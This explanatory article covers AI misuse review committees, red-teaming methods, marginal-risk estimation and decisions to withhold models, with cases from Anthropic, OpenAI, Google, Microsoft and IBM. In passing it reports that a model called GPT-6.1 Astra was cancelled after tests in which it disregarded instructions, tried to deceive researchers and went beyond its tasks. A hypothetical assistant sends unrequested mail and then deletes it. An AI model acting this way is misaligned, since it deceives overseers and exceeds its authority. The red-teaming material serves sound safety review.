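# Misuse review committees and the withholding of AI tools from release

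## What misuse review and withholding mean

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. Without human help, the model could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. Anthropic gave access only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

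Misuse is harm that a person does on purpose with an AI system. A misuse review is a company's examination, usually before release, of how people could misuse a new tool. The company asks how much harm the release would make possible that was not possible before, and whether it can release the tool in a way that keeps most of its value and prevents most of that harm. Withholding is one of several possible outcomes of the review, and it means keeping a finished tool, or part of it, from the public temporarily or permanently.

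### Dual use and marginal risk

A capability is called dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A locksmith can use lock picks to open the door for a tenant who has lost her keys, and a burglar can use the same picks to break into her flat. Because only the purpose differs, a manufacturer cannot easily remove the harmful use and keep the beneficial one. Anthropic gave this reason for restricting Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding flaws can be used to repair them or to attack them.

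Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what attackers can already do by other means. If every hardware shop in town sells lock picks, and most burglars break a window anyway, one more shop adds almost no risk. A new device that silently opens any lock in three seconds adds a lot. A criminal could use either product, so a reviewer who asks only whether misuse is possible can't distinguish between them.

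In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for judging freely downloadable models by the risk they add compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly assessed what the models added. This gap in the evidence does not show that the added risk is small.

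The result of a misuse review depends heavily on what the reviewer compares the tool with. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European law, has three tiers of biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the middle tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, points out, small increases in marginal risk can each be acceptable and still add up to a large increase in total risk. A company that compares each new model with last month's best model could find only small increases and miss the total. A 2021 baseline avoids this problem, but it also counts against a new model some help that attackers could already get elsewhere.

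### Who looks, who weighs and who decides

A red team is a group that a company assigns to attack a system, or to act as its malicious users, to find what could go wrong. The team reports examples of harm but does not decide whether the harm is serious enough to stop a release. If it finds no harm, that is only weak evidence that the system is safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, testers often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources, and the results depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools that the model can use.

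A review committee is a permanent group of people from several professions inside a company who examine a product's risks and approve, restrict or refuse it. The committee considers the red team's examples alongside other evidence and asks how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what honest users would lose if the company held the product back. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses a somewhat broader body that could oversee releases, commission red teams, report to the directors and perhaps veto or delay a launch. Schuett and colleagues see a trade-off in where to put it. Insiders get information easily, but management can disband their group, and they have little protection if they argue for unwelcome measures. An outside body can bind the company by contract, which is why few companies would want one. The only board with binding powers that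 they could find was Meta's Oversight Board, and its powers covered the moderation of posts, not the release of AI models.

Someone other than the reviewers therefore usually makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the result. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the recommendations range from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protections. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and a single official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, determines how a new model changes the company's overall assessment of catastrophic risk. The chipmaker NVIDIA gives a committee more power, at least in its written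 policy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that policy requires a business unit's leader to approve a model with the second-highest of five risk scores, and an independent committee to approve one with the highest.

These arrangements change quickly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the Preparedness Framework was under revision. According to the OECD's summary of press reports, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team the same month and moved its duties to other groups. The team had monitored catastrophic risks. Written rules also do not cover every decision. For example, Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

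Executives and directors also have a financial interest in releasing products, which can conflict with a committee's advice. OpenAI's directors work under an unusual restriction. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company restructure, they obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only its mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. Outsiders would probably struggle to verify what the directors had considered.

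### Why several professions

An AI assistant could learn a person's writing style from old emails, then write and send mail in that style. The engineers who built it would know how many emails it needs to imitate someone convincingly and how easily a user could get round a filter. They may well picture the attacker as someone like themselves, skilled and curious. A security specialist who has worked on payment fraud would know that criminals already write passable letters in a manager's name, and that they spend their time keeping up the correspondence once the accountant writes back, which the assistant would do for them.

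Neither of them would necessarily think of a jealous former husband who has no technical skill but has ten years of his wife's messages. A social scientist who studies domestic abuse would probably think of him first. A lawyer would want to know whether the company may keep the logs that everyone else relies on to catch abuse, and whether anyone could enforce a ban in the terms of use.

Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise, and argue that members with different backgrounds are more likely to identify unprecedented risks. Their argument rests on plausibility, though the fact that red-team results vary with the make-up of the team gives it some support. Companies also seek outside expertise. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief, that OpenAI planned a "Frontier Risk Council" to bring experienced cyber defenders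 into close contact with its staff. However, Schuett and colleagues warn that an extra layer of review can backfire, because other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board to do it for them.

### From release to cancellation

A committee usually has options between a plain yes and a plain no. The table lists the common outcomes, from mildest to most severe.

| Outcome | What the public gets | Can the company reverse it? |
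|---|---|---|
| Release | The tool, open to all | Yes, if the tool runs on the company's servers; no, if the company has published the weights |
| Release with safeguards | The tool, with refusals, filters, monitoring or identity checks | Yes, and it can tighten the safeguards later; the same exception for published weights |
| Staged release | A weaker version, or access for a small audience, then more as evidence comes in | It can stop at any stage, but cannot recall weights already published |
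| Trusted access | Nothing, except for vetted users with a stated purpose | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Publication of results without the tool | A description of what the tool does | It can release the tool later, but cannot take back what readers have learned |
| Internal use only | Nothing; staff go on using the tool | Yes |
| Cancellation | Nothing; the company drops the planned release | Yes, as long as it keeps the model |

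The order is rough because trusted access gives a powerful tool to a few people, while a published paper reaches everyone, including attackers. Schuett and colleagues note that people can misuse research findings too. A committee worried about a chemical recipe might reasonably prefer giving a few vetted users access to the tool over publishing a detailed article.

A high danger rating can also lead to different decisions about release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical", the top level of its scale for cybersecurity capability, and prepared to release it with stronger safeguards. Meta's framework rules out release one level lower, at "High", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The labels are not equivalent, because OpenAI grades what a model can do and Meta grades the risk.

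Published weights are the exception throughout the right-hand column. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. While the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users send their requests there, it can watch for abuse, close accounts, repair a safeguard for everybody at once or switch the model off. It loses these controls over downloaded copies when it publishes the weights. Websites that host the file can delete it, which hinders casual wrongdoers, but as Kapoor and colleagues explain, nobody can revoke the copies that people have already downloaded, and users can pass those copies directly to one another.

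Safeguards inside the model do not last well after publication. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A single capable team can do this and post a version without the safeguards, which people with no technical skill can then download and run.

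A company can publish a model's weights at any time but can never recall them, which is a strong reason to publish them last, after other forms of access have shown what users do. Z.AI did this with its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, broader access followed, and the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In the scheme that Tse and colleagues propose, a company releases a model's full weights if the risk is broadly acceptable, restricts or stages the release if the risk is tolerable only with added measures, and suspends the release if the model crosses a red line. If the company discovers after publishing the weights that the model crosses a red line, only defences outside the model remain.

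Publishing a model can still be the right choice. Open weights let independent researchers inspect it and let defenders run it on their own machines, and these benefits are as hard to undo as the risks. A company that withholds a capability probably delays its wider availability by only months unless other developers hold back too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, depending on the capability, and links them to many misuse incidents.

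### Misuse and three other grounds for holding back

Companies have also held products back because of bias, accidents and misalignment, which is researchers' term for model behaviour that conflicts with what people intend. A fraudster who uses the email assistant to impersonate a manager is misusing it. The assistant is biased if it writes colder replies to people with foreign names, causes an accident if it sends a confidential contract to the wrong person, and is misaligned if it sends letters nobody asked for and then deletes them from the outbox.

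Company frameworks make similar distinctions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s summary, Google treats misuse and misalignment as separate risks, and the Canadian developer Cohere separates malicious use from harm in ordinary use, such as illegal discrimination. OpenAI lists loss of control separately from cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. The categories sometimes overlap. OpenAI's weapons category includes accidents as well as attacks, and Tse and colleagues describe how developers can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it further on harmless data, which makes later misuse easier.

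The grounds for withholding a tool should be kept separate because they call for different remedies. Vetting users works against misuse, where the harm begins with the user's intention. It does not protect the people with foreign names, whom an honest user of the email assistant would wrong without noticing. It would not have helped with GPT-6.1 Astra either. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) relays a newspaper report that OpenAI dropped the model's launch after internal tests in which it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

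Internal use only, near the severe end of the table, protects well against outside criminals but poorly against a misbehaving model, because the model would be working among the company's own systems. For this reason, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing whether an early version of Mythos Preview might damage its internal infrastructure before letting staff use that version widely.

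## How reviewers take the part of an attacker

Asking in general terms whether a tool is dangerous mostly produces general answers, so reviewers name a kind of attacker, ask what that person would want from the tool, and try to get it. This approach, called adversarial framing, is older than AI. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), the American military coined the term "red-teaming" for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union. Computer security firms later adopted the name and the practice.

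### From a named attacker to a recommendation

A thorough review has roughly eight steps, illustrated here with a made-up tool and made-up figures. Suppose a company has built a tool that works out where an ordinary photograph was taken, often down to the street. Journalists could use it to check whether a picture of a bombed hospital comes from the city in the caption.

The reviewers begin by choosing threat actors, the kinds of attacker they will assume. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that a general-purpose system has an almost endless number of possible malicious uses. They suggest looking for the important ones by asking experts, studying past abuse of similar products, reading published lists of risks, noting what worries policymakers and searching high-risk systems for weak points. For the photo tool, reviewers who study past abuse of social media would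 think of a man looking for a former partner who has moved away to escape him. They might add a secret police force hunting an exiled critic.

Next they write down each attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. The former partner wants one address. He has no technical skill, but he has months to spare and some recent photographs. The secret police employ analysts who can already work out by hand where a picture was taken, so the tool might save them time without letting them do anything new. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), teams that test computer networks model the goals, resources and methods of specific attackers, but AI red teams often fail to do so rigorously. The paper recommends defining the assumed attacker as specifically as possible and keeping to that definition. Otherwise testers may report whatever they can make a system do, and the committee can't tell whether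 anyone would want to do it.

The reviewers then trace the path from the tool to the harm. The man must have a photograph, work out where it was taken, confirm that the woman lives there and was not just visiting, and go there. Microsoft's AI Red Team prefers to start from the possible harm and then ask how an attacker could cause it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends this order because tests planned this way are more likely to find real-world risks. The team describes each case by the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness that makes the attack possible and the impact. The actor may be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

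Reviewers can rarely test every step, so they start with the one at which the attacker is now most likely to fail. For an attacker who has a car and photographs of a street but can't find it, that step is finding the street, and a tool that planned his drive would hardly help him. To test this step, the reviewers could ask 100 colleagues for pictures of the streets where they live, give the pictures to testers with no special training, and count how many of the homes the testers find in an afternoon. This test puts nobody outside the company at risk.

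To learn what the tool adds, reviewers need a second group of testers to attempt the same task using only maps and search engines. This comparison is called an uplift trial, and Anthropic has run such trials for biological risks. If testers find 30 of 100 homes with the tool and 5 without it, the tool has helped them find 25 more.

The reviewers now propose safeguards against this attacker. The tool could name the city but not the street, refuse pictures of private houses, or keep records that let staff notice an account that sends forty photographs of the same woman. Each safeguard also has drawbacks for honest users. The journalist with the picture of the hospital needs the street, and may not want the company to keep a record of the search.

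Then the testers attack again as the same man, now looking for a way around the refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues call repeated rounds of attack and repair "break-fix cycles", and Microsoft used them on its Phi-3 language models. One round is seldom enough, because a repair can introduce new risks. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim, as in the rest of computer security, to make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker, and they don't expect to end up with a system that nobody can break. This approach should work better against a thief who wants quick money than against a man who would happily spend a year looking for one woman.

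Finally, the reviewers write a recommendation. It should state which attackers they assumed, what they measured, what they only guessed, which safeguards they want and how much harm would remain with those safeguards in place. For the photo tool, they might advise giving city-level answers to everyone and street-level answers only to newsrooms whose identity the company has checked, with another review after three months. Reviewers need not fix the problems they find. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the remedies.

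### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein, then at Georgetown University, and Sastry, then at OpenAI, sort the evidence about a possible misuse into three stages. At the plausibility stage, researchers ask whether the system can do the harmful thing. At the performance stage, they ask how well it does so. At the stage of observed use, they ask whether people actually use it that way.

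Experts in the field list the skills that the task requires, decide what would count as success, and try to do the task with the system. One success is enough to show that misuse is plausible. The experts don't have to attempt the dangerous task itself. For example, a system that can design new harmless compounds could plausibly design harmful ones. A near miss can also count, because developers often improve a system after its first tests. Goldstein and Sastry suggest leaving a safety margin for this.

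A tester's failure to get dangerous behavior from a model is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may have an ability that nobody has yet found the right way to bring out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. In one study they cite, a model did better when researchers put the words "Take a deep breath" before the request. A tester who did not think of those words would have underestimated the model. Testers can be more confident in a negative result if they train the model for the dangerous task and it still fails. OpenAI applied this idea in 2025 when it tested its open-weight model for deliberate misuse.

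At the performance stage, researchers need to know how reliable, cheap and easy to use the system is, and whether it is better than the alternatives. They can give it a fixed test, run an experiment or model an attacker's costs. Goldstein and Sastry describe a field experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often, so someone who used a model to fake public opinion could expect to get replies.

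A striking result can be hard to interpret without a comparison. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and policymakers took notice. But the exercise did not show whether the chatbot was any better than a search engine, and later studies that measured the difference had more mixed results. Researchers also cannot ethically run some tests, such as giving a new system to a Russian propaganda agency to find out how the agency would use it.

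Evidence of observed use comes from the company's monitoring of its users, from journalists and other outside investigators, and from incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording what people use the system for, who they are and how often they use it, because any of these may differ from what reviewers expected. For example, reviewers might fear that terrorists will ask a model for new chemical weapons, then find that they ask for help with timing and communications. This evidence is direct but incomplete, because many attackers go undetected and may differ from those who get caught.

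A committee deciding on a tool's first release has not yet seen how people use it, though it may have evidence from an older product. A staged release can show the committee some actual use before the tool reaches everyone.

Evidence that an attack is plausible is easily mistaken for evidence of how well it would work. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, Microsoft's testers played a scammer and built a prototype that could hold a deceptive conversation without human help. This showed that automated scams were plausible, but the paper does not report how many people the prototype would fool or how it would compare with a human swindler. A committee would need to know both to judge the added harm.

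### Estimating the added harm

A simple formula turns the results of such tests into a rough estimate of marginal risk:

Added successes = N(1 − s)(p1 − p0)

N is the number of attackers, s is the share of them that the safeguards stop, and p1 and p0 are an attacker's chances of success with and without the tool. Without the tool, N × p0 attackers succeed. With it, the attackers stopped by the safeguards return to their old methods and still succeed at rate p0, while the other N(1 − s) succeed at the higher rate p1. The formula gives the difference between the two totals.

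For the photo tool, suppose that 2,000 people are trying to find someone who is hiding from them. The trial gave p1 = 0.30 and p0 = 0.05, and in the second round of attacks the safeguards stopped 60 per cent of the testers, so s = 0.6. Without the tool, 100 of the 2,000 would succeed. With it, the safeguards stop 1,200, of whom 60 succeed anyway, and 800 get through, of whom 240 succeed. The total is 300, so the tool adds 200 successes.

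| Case (N = 2,000 and p1 = 0.30 throughout) | Added successes |
|---|---|
| Starting case: s = 0.60, p0 = 0.05 | 200 |
| No safeguards: s = 0 | 500 |
| Stronger safeguards: s = 0.90 | 50 |
| Better existing methods: p0 = 0.15 | 120 |
| Existing methods nearly as good as the tool: p0 = 0.25 | 40 |
| Stronger safeguards and good existing methods: s = 0.90, p0 = 0.25 | 10 |

The added harm is proportional to 1 − s, so late improvements in the safeguards matter more than they seem to. Raising s from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the added harm, just as raising it from 0 to 0.50 does.

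A committee is likely to argue most about p0, the chance that an attacker succeeds without the company's tool. If a rival releases a similar tool and p0 rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the company's tool adds 40 successes instead of 200, even though the tool is the same. By this reasoning, each company has a better case for releasing its tool once another has released a similar one. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's, keeps p0 at 0.05.

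The inputs are also imprecise. With 100 homes in each half of the trial, chance alone gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for p1 − p0 of about 0.15 to 0.35, or 120 to 280 added successes. The former partner has months to search, rather than the one afternoon the testers had. More time would probably raise both rates, but nobody can tell from the trial whether it would widen or narrow the gap. The formula leaves out the tool's benefits, and it counts only addresses found, so a committee would still have to consider what the men do when they arrive.

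The formula is of little use for rare catastrophes because it depends on a probability that no one can measure. Suppose ten groups want to start an epidemic, safeguards stop six of them, and a model raises each remaining group's chance of success by one in a thousand. The model then adds 0.004 expected successes. If a success would kill 100,000 people, that amounts to 400 expected deaths. To be 95 per cent confident that a chance is below one in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 independent trials without a success, and here they could test only harmless substitutes for the real task.

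Attackers also adapt. If each attacker who is stopped tries twice more, and each attempt has the same independent 60 per cent chance of being stopped, the safeguards stop only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, of attackers. The tool then adds about 392 successes. If somebody publishes a method that defeats the safeguards completely, the number rises to 500. The attackers who get through may also be more skilful, in which case the average p1 is too low for them.

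Usually nobody knows N, and the tool itself can increase it. Finding a person by hand is tedious, and some people who would never have bothered may try once it takes a minute. A reviewer who counts only existing stalkers could therefore miss most of the harm. Suppose the tool attracts 3,000 newcomers. They would have had no successes without it, so it adds all 3,000 × 0.4 × 0.30 = 360 of their successes to the original 200.

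### How companies do it in practice

Companies publish little about their reviews. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) compiled accounts of six exercises from public reports and news stories, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and noted that industry teams do not disclose all their methods. Much of what outsiders know therefore comes from interviews, in which people may make their work sound tidier than it is. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers interviewed 22 practitioners and tried to reduce this problem by basing the questions on datasets and articles the participants had published.

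Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including company employees, contractors, university researchers and an outside expert on risk. The interviewees' average age was 26, two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. A senior committee at an American company may not work the same way.

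Ren and colleagues divide the typical work into four parts: guessing at the risks, planning tests, running them and proposing remedies. Some of this work hardly involves imagining an attacker. One participant, who checked an automatic commenter on a social media platform, worked through his share of a fixed list of keywords. Another received an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make a government chatbot repeat them. Another company came closer to taking the part of an attacker by recruiting unusually aggressive users and placing them among its professional testers. Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release.

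Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people from industry, government, universities and elsewhere for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study for the research institute Data & Society. They held nearly all the interviews in 2023 and also observed three public events. They found participants through their own networks and by referral, and did not aim for a representative sample. Most of the practitioners thought red teaming was most effective just before release, after other checks. One said her team did it only for major releases because a full exercise for every small change would be too expensive.

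Singh and colleagues also divide the work into four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access, ask them to bring out bad behaviour, and analyse the results. Neither this list nor the one from Ren and colleagues has a separate step for estimating how much the tool adds to what an attacker can already do. Singh and colleagues mention one such comparison, the research organisation RAND's study of biological attacks. If the interviews are a fair guide, many red teams provide evidence that misuse is plausible and leave the committee to estimate the marginal risk.

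The testers' instructions also affect what they find. The organisers of a public exercise at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference gave participants 21 categories of harm to avoid gaps. But one practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people with a list tend to rely on it and reproduce the problems already on it. Open instructions give testers more room to find new problems, but do not guarantee that they will. When Anthropic paid crowdworkers to make a model misbehave, some wrote one insult template and changed a word or two each time to finish the tasks faster.

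Microsoft established its AI Red Team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had conducted more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In 2021 it looked mainly for ordinary security flaws, and since then it has increasingly tested for harmful content as well. The team found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft advise testers to prioritize simple attacks, since real attackers tend to choose them.

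The paper does not list the team members' professions. It says the team grew out of earlier red teaming at the company and relies on others for knowledge it lacks. Colleagues at Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine are helping to write guidelines for testing how chatbots treat people in distress. In several operations, subject specialists judged material that neither the team nor a language model could assess. Much of the professional variety therefore seems to come from outside the team, and it is unclear how much exists within it. The paper is also Microsoft's account of its own work. It describes one flaw that a product team repaired, but gives no overall figure for how many findings led to repairs or delayed a release.

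### Objections and replies

Reviewers may imagine attackers who resemble themselves, which Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring. They cite American government analysts in the 1980s who worried that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would break into American networks. The threat that emerged came from criminals who used encryption to hide their activities, including the exchange of child sexual abuse material. Gillespie and colleagues see a similar failing in early social media companies, which relied on their own employees to recognise harmful content and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. Knowing a product too well can also limit the attacks a tester imagines. A participant in a study by Ren and colleagues said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model look for flaws in the training, where defenders already expect attacks.

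The obvious remedy is to bring in other people. The practitioners Singh and colleagues interviewed wanted expertise in AI, in the field where people will use the system, and in the lives of the groups it might harm. But one, an AI governance specialist, complained that companies recruit people off the street with no training in testing and then treat their results as valid. Recruiting experts is also limited because experts on stalking, for example, are not stalkers themselves. A written description of the assumed attacker helps more modestly, because a colleague can read it and object. Observing actual use is probably the best correction, since it replaces imagined attackers with real ones, although only those who have been detected.

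A more damaging objection is that companies ignore what their red teams find. One tester told Ren and colleagues that his team had found a flaw in the basic design of a weather forecasting product. Company leaders at first thought the team's fabricated disaster reports might make good publicity, but when they understood the flaw, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second worst in the industry at AI safety, not the worst. The contractors in Singh and colleagues' study made a milder complaint, that companies rarely told them what had happened to their findings.

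Ren and colleagues propose involving red teams from the design stage onwards, when changes are easier to make and testers are less likely to be seen as saboteurs. Some of the practitioners in the Data & Society study wanted companies to publish their results. That would make findings harder to hide, but attackers could read the reports, and a company that must publish may order easier tests. Goldstein and Sastry discuss outside testers and independent overseers, who have less reason to play down a risk before a launch. But outside testers often have to sign confidentiality agreements, which may keep them from speaking up if the company does nothing. Neither interview study tested whether these proposals work.

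Companies sometimes have a good reason not to act at once. A practitioner whose employer had drafted him into red teaming told Singh and colleagues that nobody can make policy from a single example. Somebody has to look for more cases, see whether they form a pattern, and measure how often the problem occurs. This justifies a delay if the company goes on to do the measuring.

The work can also harm the people who do it. A tester may have to adopt the persona of a harasser, a sex trafficker or a terrorist, invent that person's plan, and read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues warn of moral injury, the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code. They acknowledge that there is little research on red teamers, and their essay relies mainly on studies of content moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Interviews by Ren and colleagues support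 this concern. Most of the companies they covered offered no formal psychological support. At one, men who sorted AI-generated pornography complained of its effect on them, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they thought less likely to leave.

Employers can warn testers about disturbing material, let them refuse a topic, and encourage breaks and mutual support. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that offering a therapist is enough, because people who fear for their jobs may not go, and an organiser may then wrongly conclude that everyone is well. Automation can do part of the work, and Microsoft's team uses its own software to generate attacks and score the answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to judge the difficult cases. One of the testers in China also pointed out that somebody has to label the harmful material used to train the automatic tools.

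## Review committees at Google, Microsoft and IBM, 2017 to 2021

Companies rarely describe how they weigh a red team's findings against the value of a product. An early exception came in September 2021, when the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM told Reuters about projects that their internal committees had stopped or restricted. According to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control*, technology companies acknowledged that five years earlier they had launched chatbots and photo-tagging services with few ethical safeguards, and had dealt with misuse or biased results in later updates. Microsoft set up a committee in 2017 to review new services from the start, and Google and IBM did so in 2018.

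These committees reviewed projects for serious harm of any kind. Misuse was one reason to refuse a project, but most of their best-known refusals were over bias or privacy.

### Members, referral and powers

The table shows the five bodies as they stood in about 2021.

| Body | Members | Cases | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's "Lemonaid" | About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Proposed deals with customers | Could turn down a deal and set policy for later ones |
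| Google Cloud's "Iced Tea" | A mixed group from several functions | Google Cloud's own AI products | Could recommend against a product, or reopen the case of one already on sale |
| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council | More than a dozen senior executives and engineers, in rotation | Hard cases, and those affecting several products | Could stop a project and set policy for the whole company |
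| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel | Specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering | Uses that could seriously harm a person's safety, prospects or rights | Could advise against a project or limit it; senior leaders decided novel cases |
| IBM's AI Ethics Board | About 20 heads of department | Client requests and new technologies | Could decline a client's request |

Google judged projects against its AI Principles, which it published in June 2018. They set out seven objectives and four kinds of application that the company said it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Only the seventh objective, in which Google promised to limit harmful or abusive applications, deals mainly with misuse.

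According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), any employee could ask for a review of a product, research paper or partnership, and a central team also checked planned projects for risks. The team included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers as well as technical experts. It consulted earlier decisions on similar cases and worked out changes with the project's developers. Hard cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council.

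Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, had two committees of its own. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes what are evidently the same committees under plainer names, the Deal Review Committee and the Product Review Committee. It describes the deal committee as four senior executives who must all agree, whereas Reuters counted about 20 members. Reuters may have included the staff who advised the four executives.

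Microsoft's panel grew out of the Aether Committee, an advisory group founded in 2016 by Microsoft Research head Eric Horvitz and company president Brad Smith. According to *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website, a working group proposed in 2017 that Microsoft give some AI products a special review before deployment. A product qualified if its "use or misuse" had a significant chance of injuring someone physically or psychologically, damaging their legal position or opportunities in life, or restricting human rights. Microsoft has hardly changed these criteria since.

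An employee who thinks a project meets one of the criteria reports it. According to *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, Microsoft's training course for other organisations, a specially trained colleague called a Responsible AI Champ then gathers the facts and looks for an earlier decision that settles the matter. If there is none, the Sensitive Uses group discusses the case and can pass it to the full Aether Committee, which advises the company's senior leaders. Those leaders decide novel, high-impact cases. This process depends on employees recognising sensitive uses, so Microsoft trains its sales staff as well as its developers to spot them. Google also searched planned projects, which allowed it to catch cases that nobody had reported.

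IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, co-chaired its board. By 2021 the board had begun to discuss implants and wearable devices that connect brains to computers. One worry was that hackers might use them to manipulate people's thoughts.

### Credit scores, emotions and fevers

In September 2020 a financial services company asked Google Cloud to help it decide whom to lend money to. The company believed that AI could judge creditworthiness better than other methods, and Google Cloud thought such work could become a market worth billions of dollars a year. After weeks of discussion, the review committee, Lemonaid, met in October and voted unanimously against the project. Its members reasoned that the system would have to learn from past data and so might repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. They then decided to decline every deal related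 to creditworthiness until researchers found ways to deal with the bias.

Google's account shows that the vote was the latest in a series of similar decisions. Staff had worried about unfair credit decisions since 2017. The Product Review Committee decided against a creditworthiness product in 2019 and confirmed that decision in mid-2020. During 2020, the deal committee also turned down many similar custom projects. The policy was still in force at the end of 2021.

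The reason in this case was bias. A lender could use the system as Google intended, without meaning any harm, and still refuse loans unfairly.

In a less clear-cut case in 2020, the Advanced Technology Review Council held back new services that infer people's feelings. Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation team, told Reuters that the inferences could be insensitive because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings, and that the council had other reasons too. The ruling did not cover an older service, which Google had been selling since 2015 and which sorted photographs of people by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Iced Tea put that service under review in 2021. An employer or a police force could misuse such a tool, but the reason Gennai gave would also apply to a well-meaning customer.

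Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's board refused a client's request to adapt the company's facial recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. The board concluded that people could do the checks by hand, which would intrude less on privacy because nobody would keep the photographs in a database. It found that the tool would add too little benefit over manual checks to justify the intrusion.

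### Facial recognition

Google's first well-known refusal came in 2018, when product reviewers at Google Cloud proposed that the company not sell general-purpose facial recognition, which customers could have built into their own software and used to identify almost anyone. The Advanced Technology Review Council agreed, and advised the team to work on narrower products until Google had settled important questions of technology and policy. According to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews of AI*, this was one of the few outcomes the company had made public by the end of that year. Google explained the decision broadly, citing the technology's sensitive nature and potential for harm rather than misuse alone.

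Misuse was more prominent in the review of a narrower product, a tool that recognises celebrities in film and television archives. Google commissioned a human rights assessment from the non-profit organisation BSR, which warned that customers might use the tool for surveillance. Google adopted BSR's recommendations by giving access only to vetted media companies, defining "celebrity" narrowly, and letting celebrities opt out. Customers cannot add names to the list, even for private use, so a stalker with an account could not add his former partner. This is an early case of trusted access that also limits what trusted customers can do.

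Smith disclosed Microsoft's own refusals in a talk at Stanford University in April 2019. A Californian law enforcement agency had wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to compare the face of anyone they pulled over with a database of suspects. Smith said the company had refused because its system, trained mostly on pictures of white men, would have led police to hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often than others. Microsoft's objection was therefore to bias, which would probably have caused wrongful stops or arrests even if no officer intended them.

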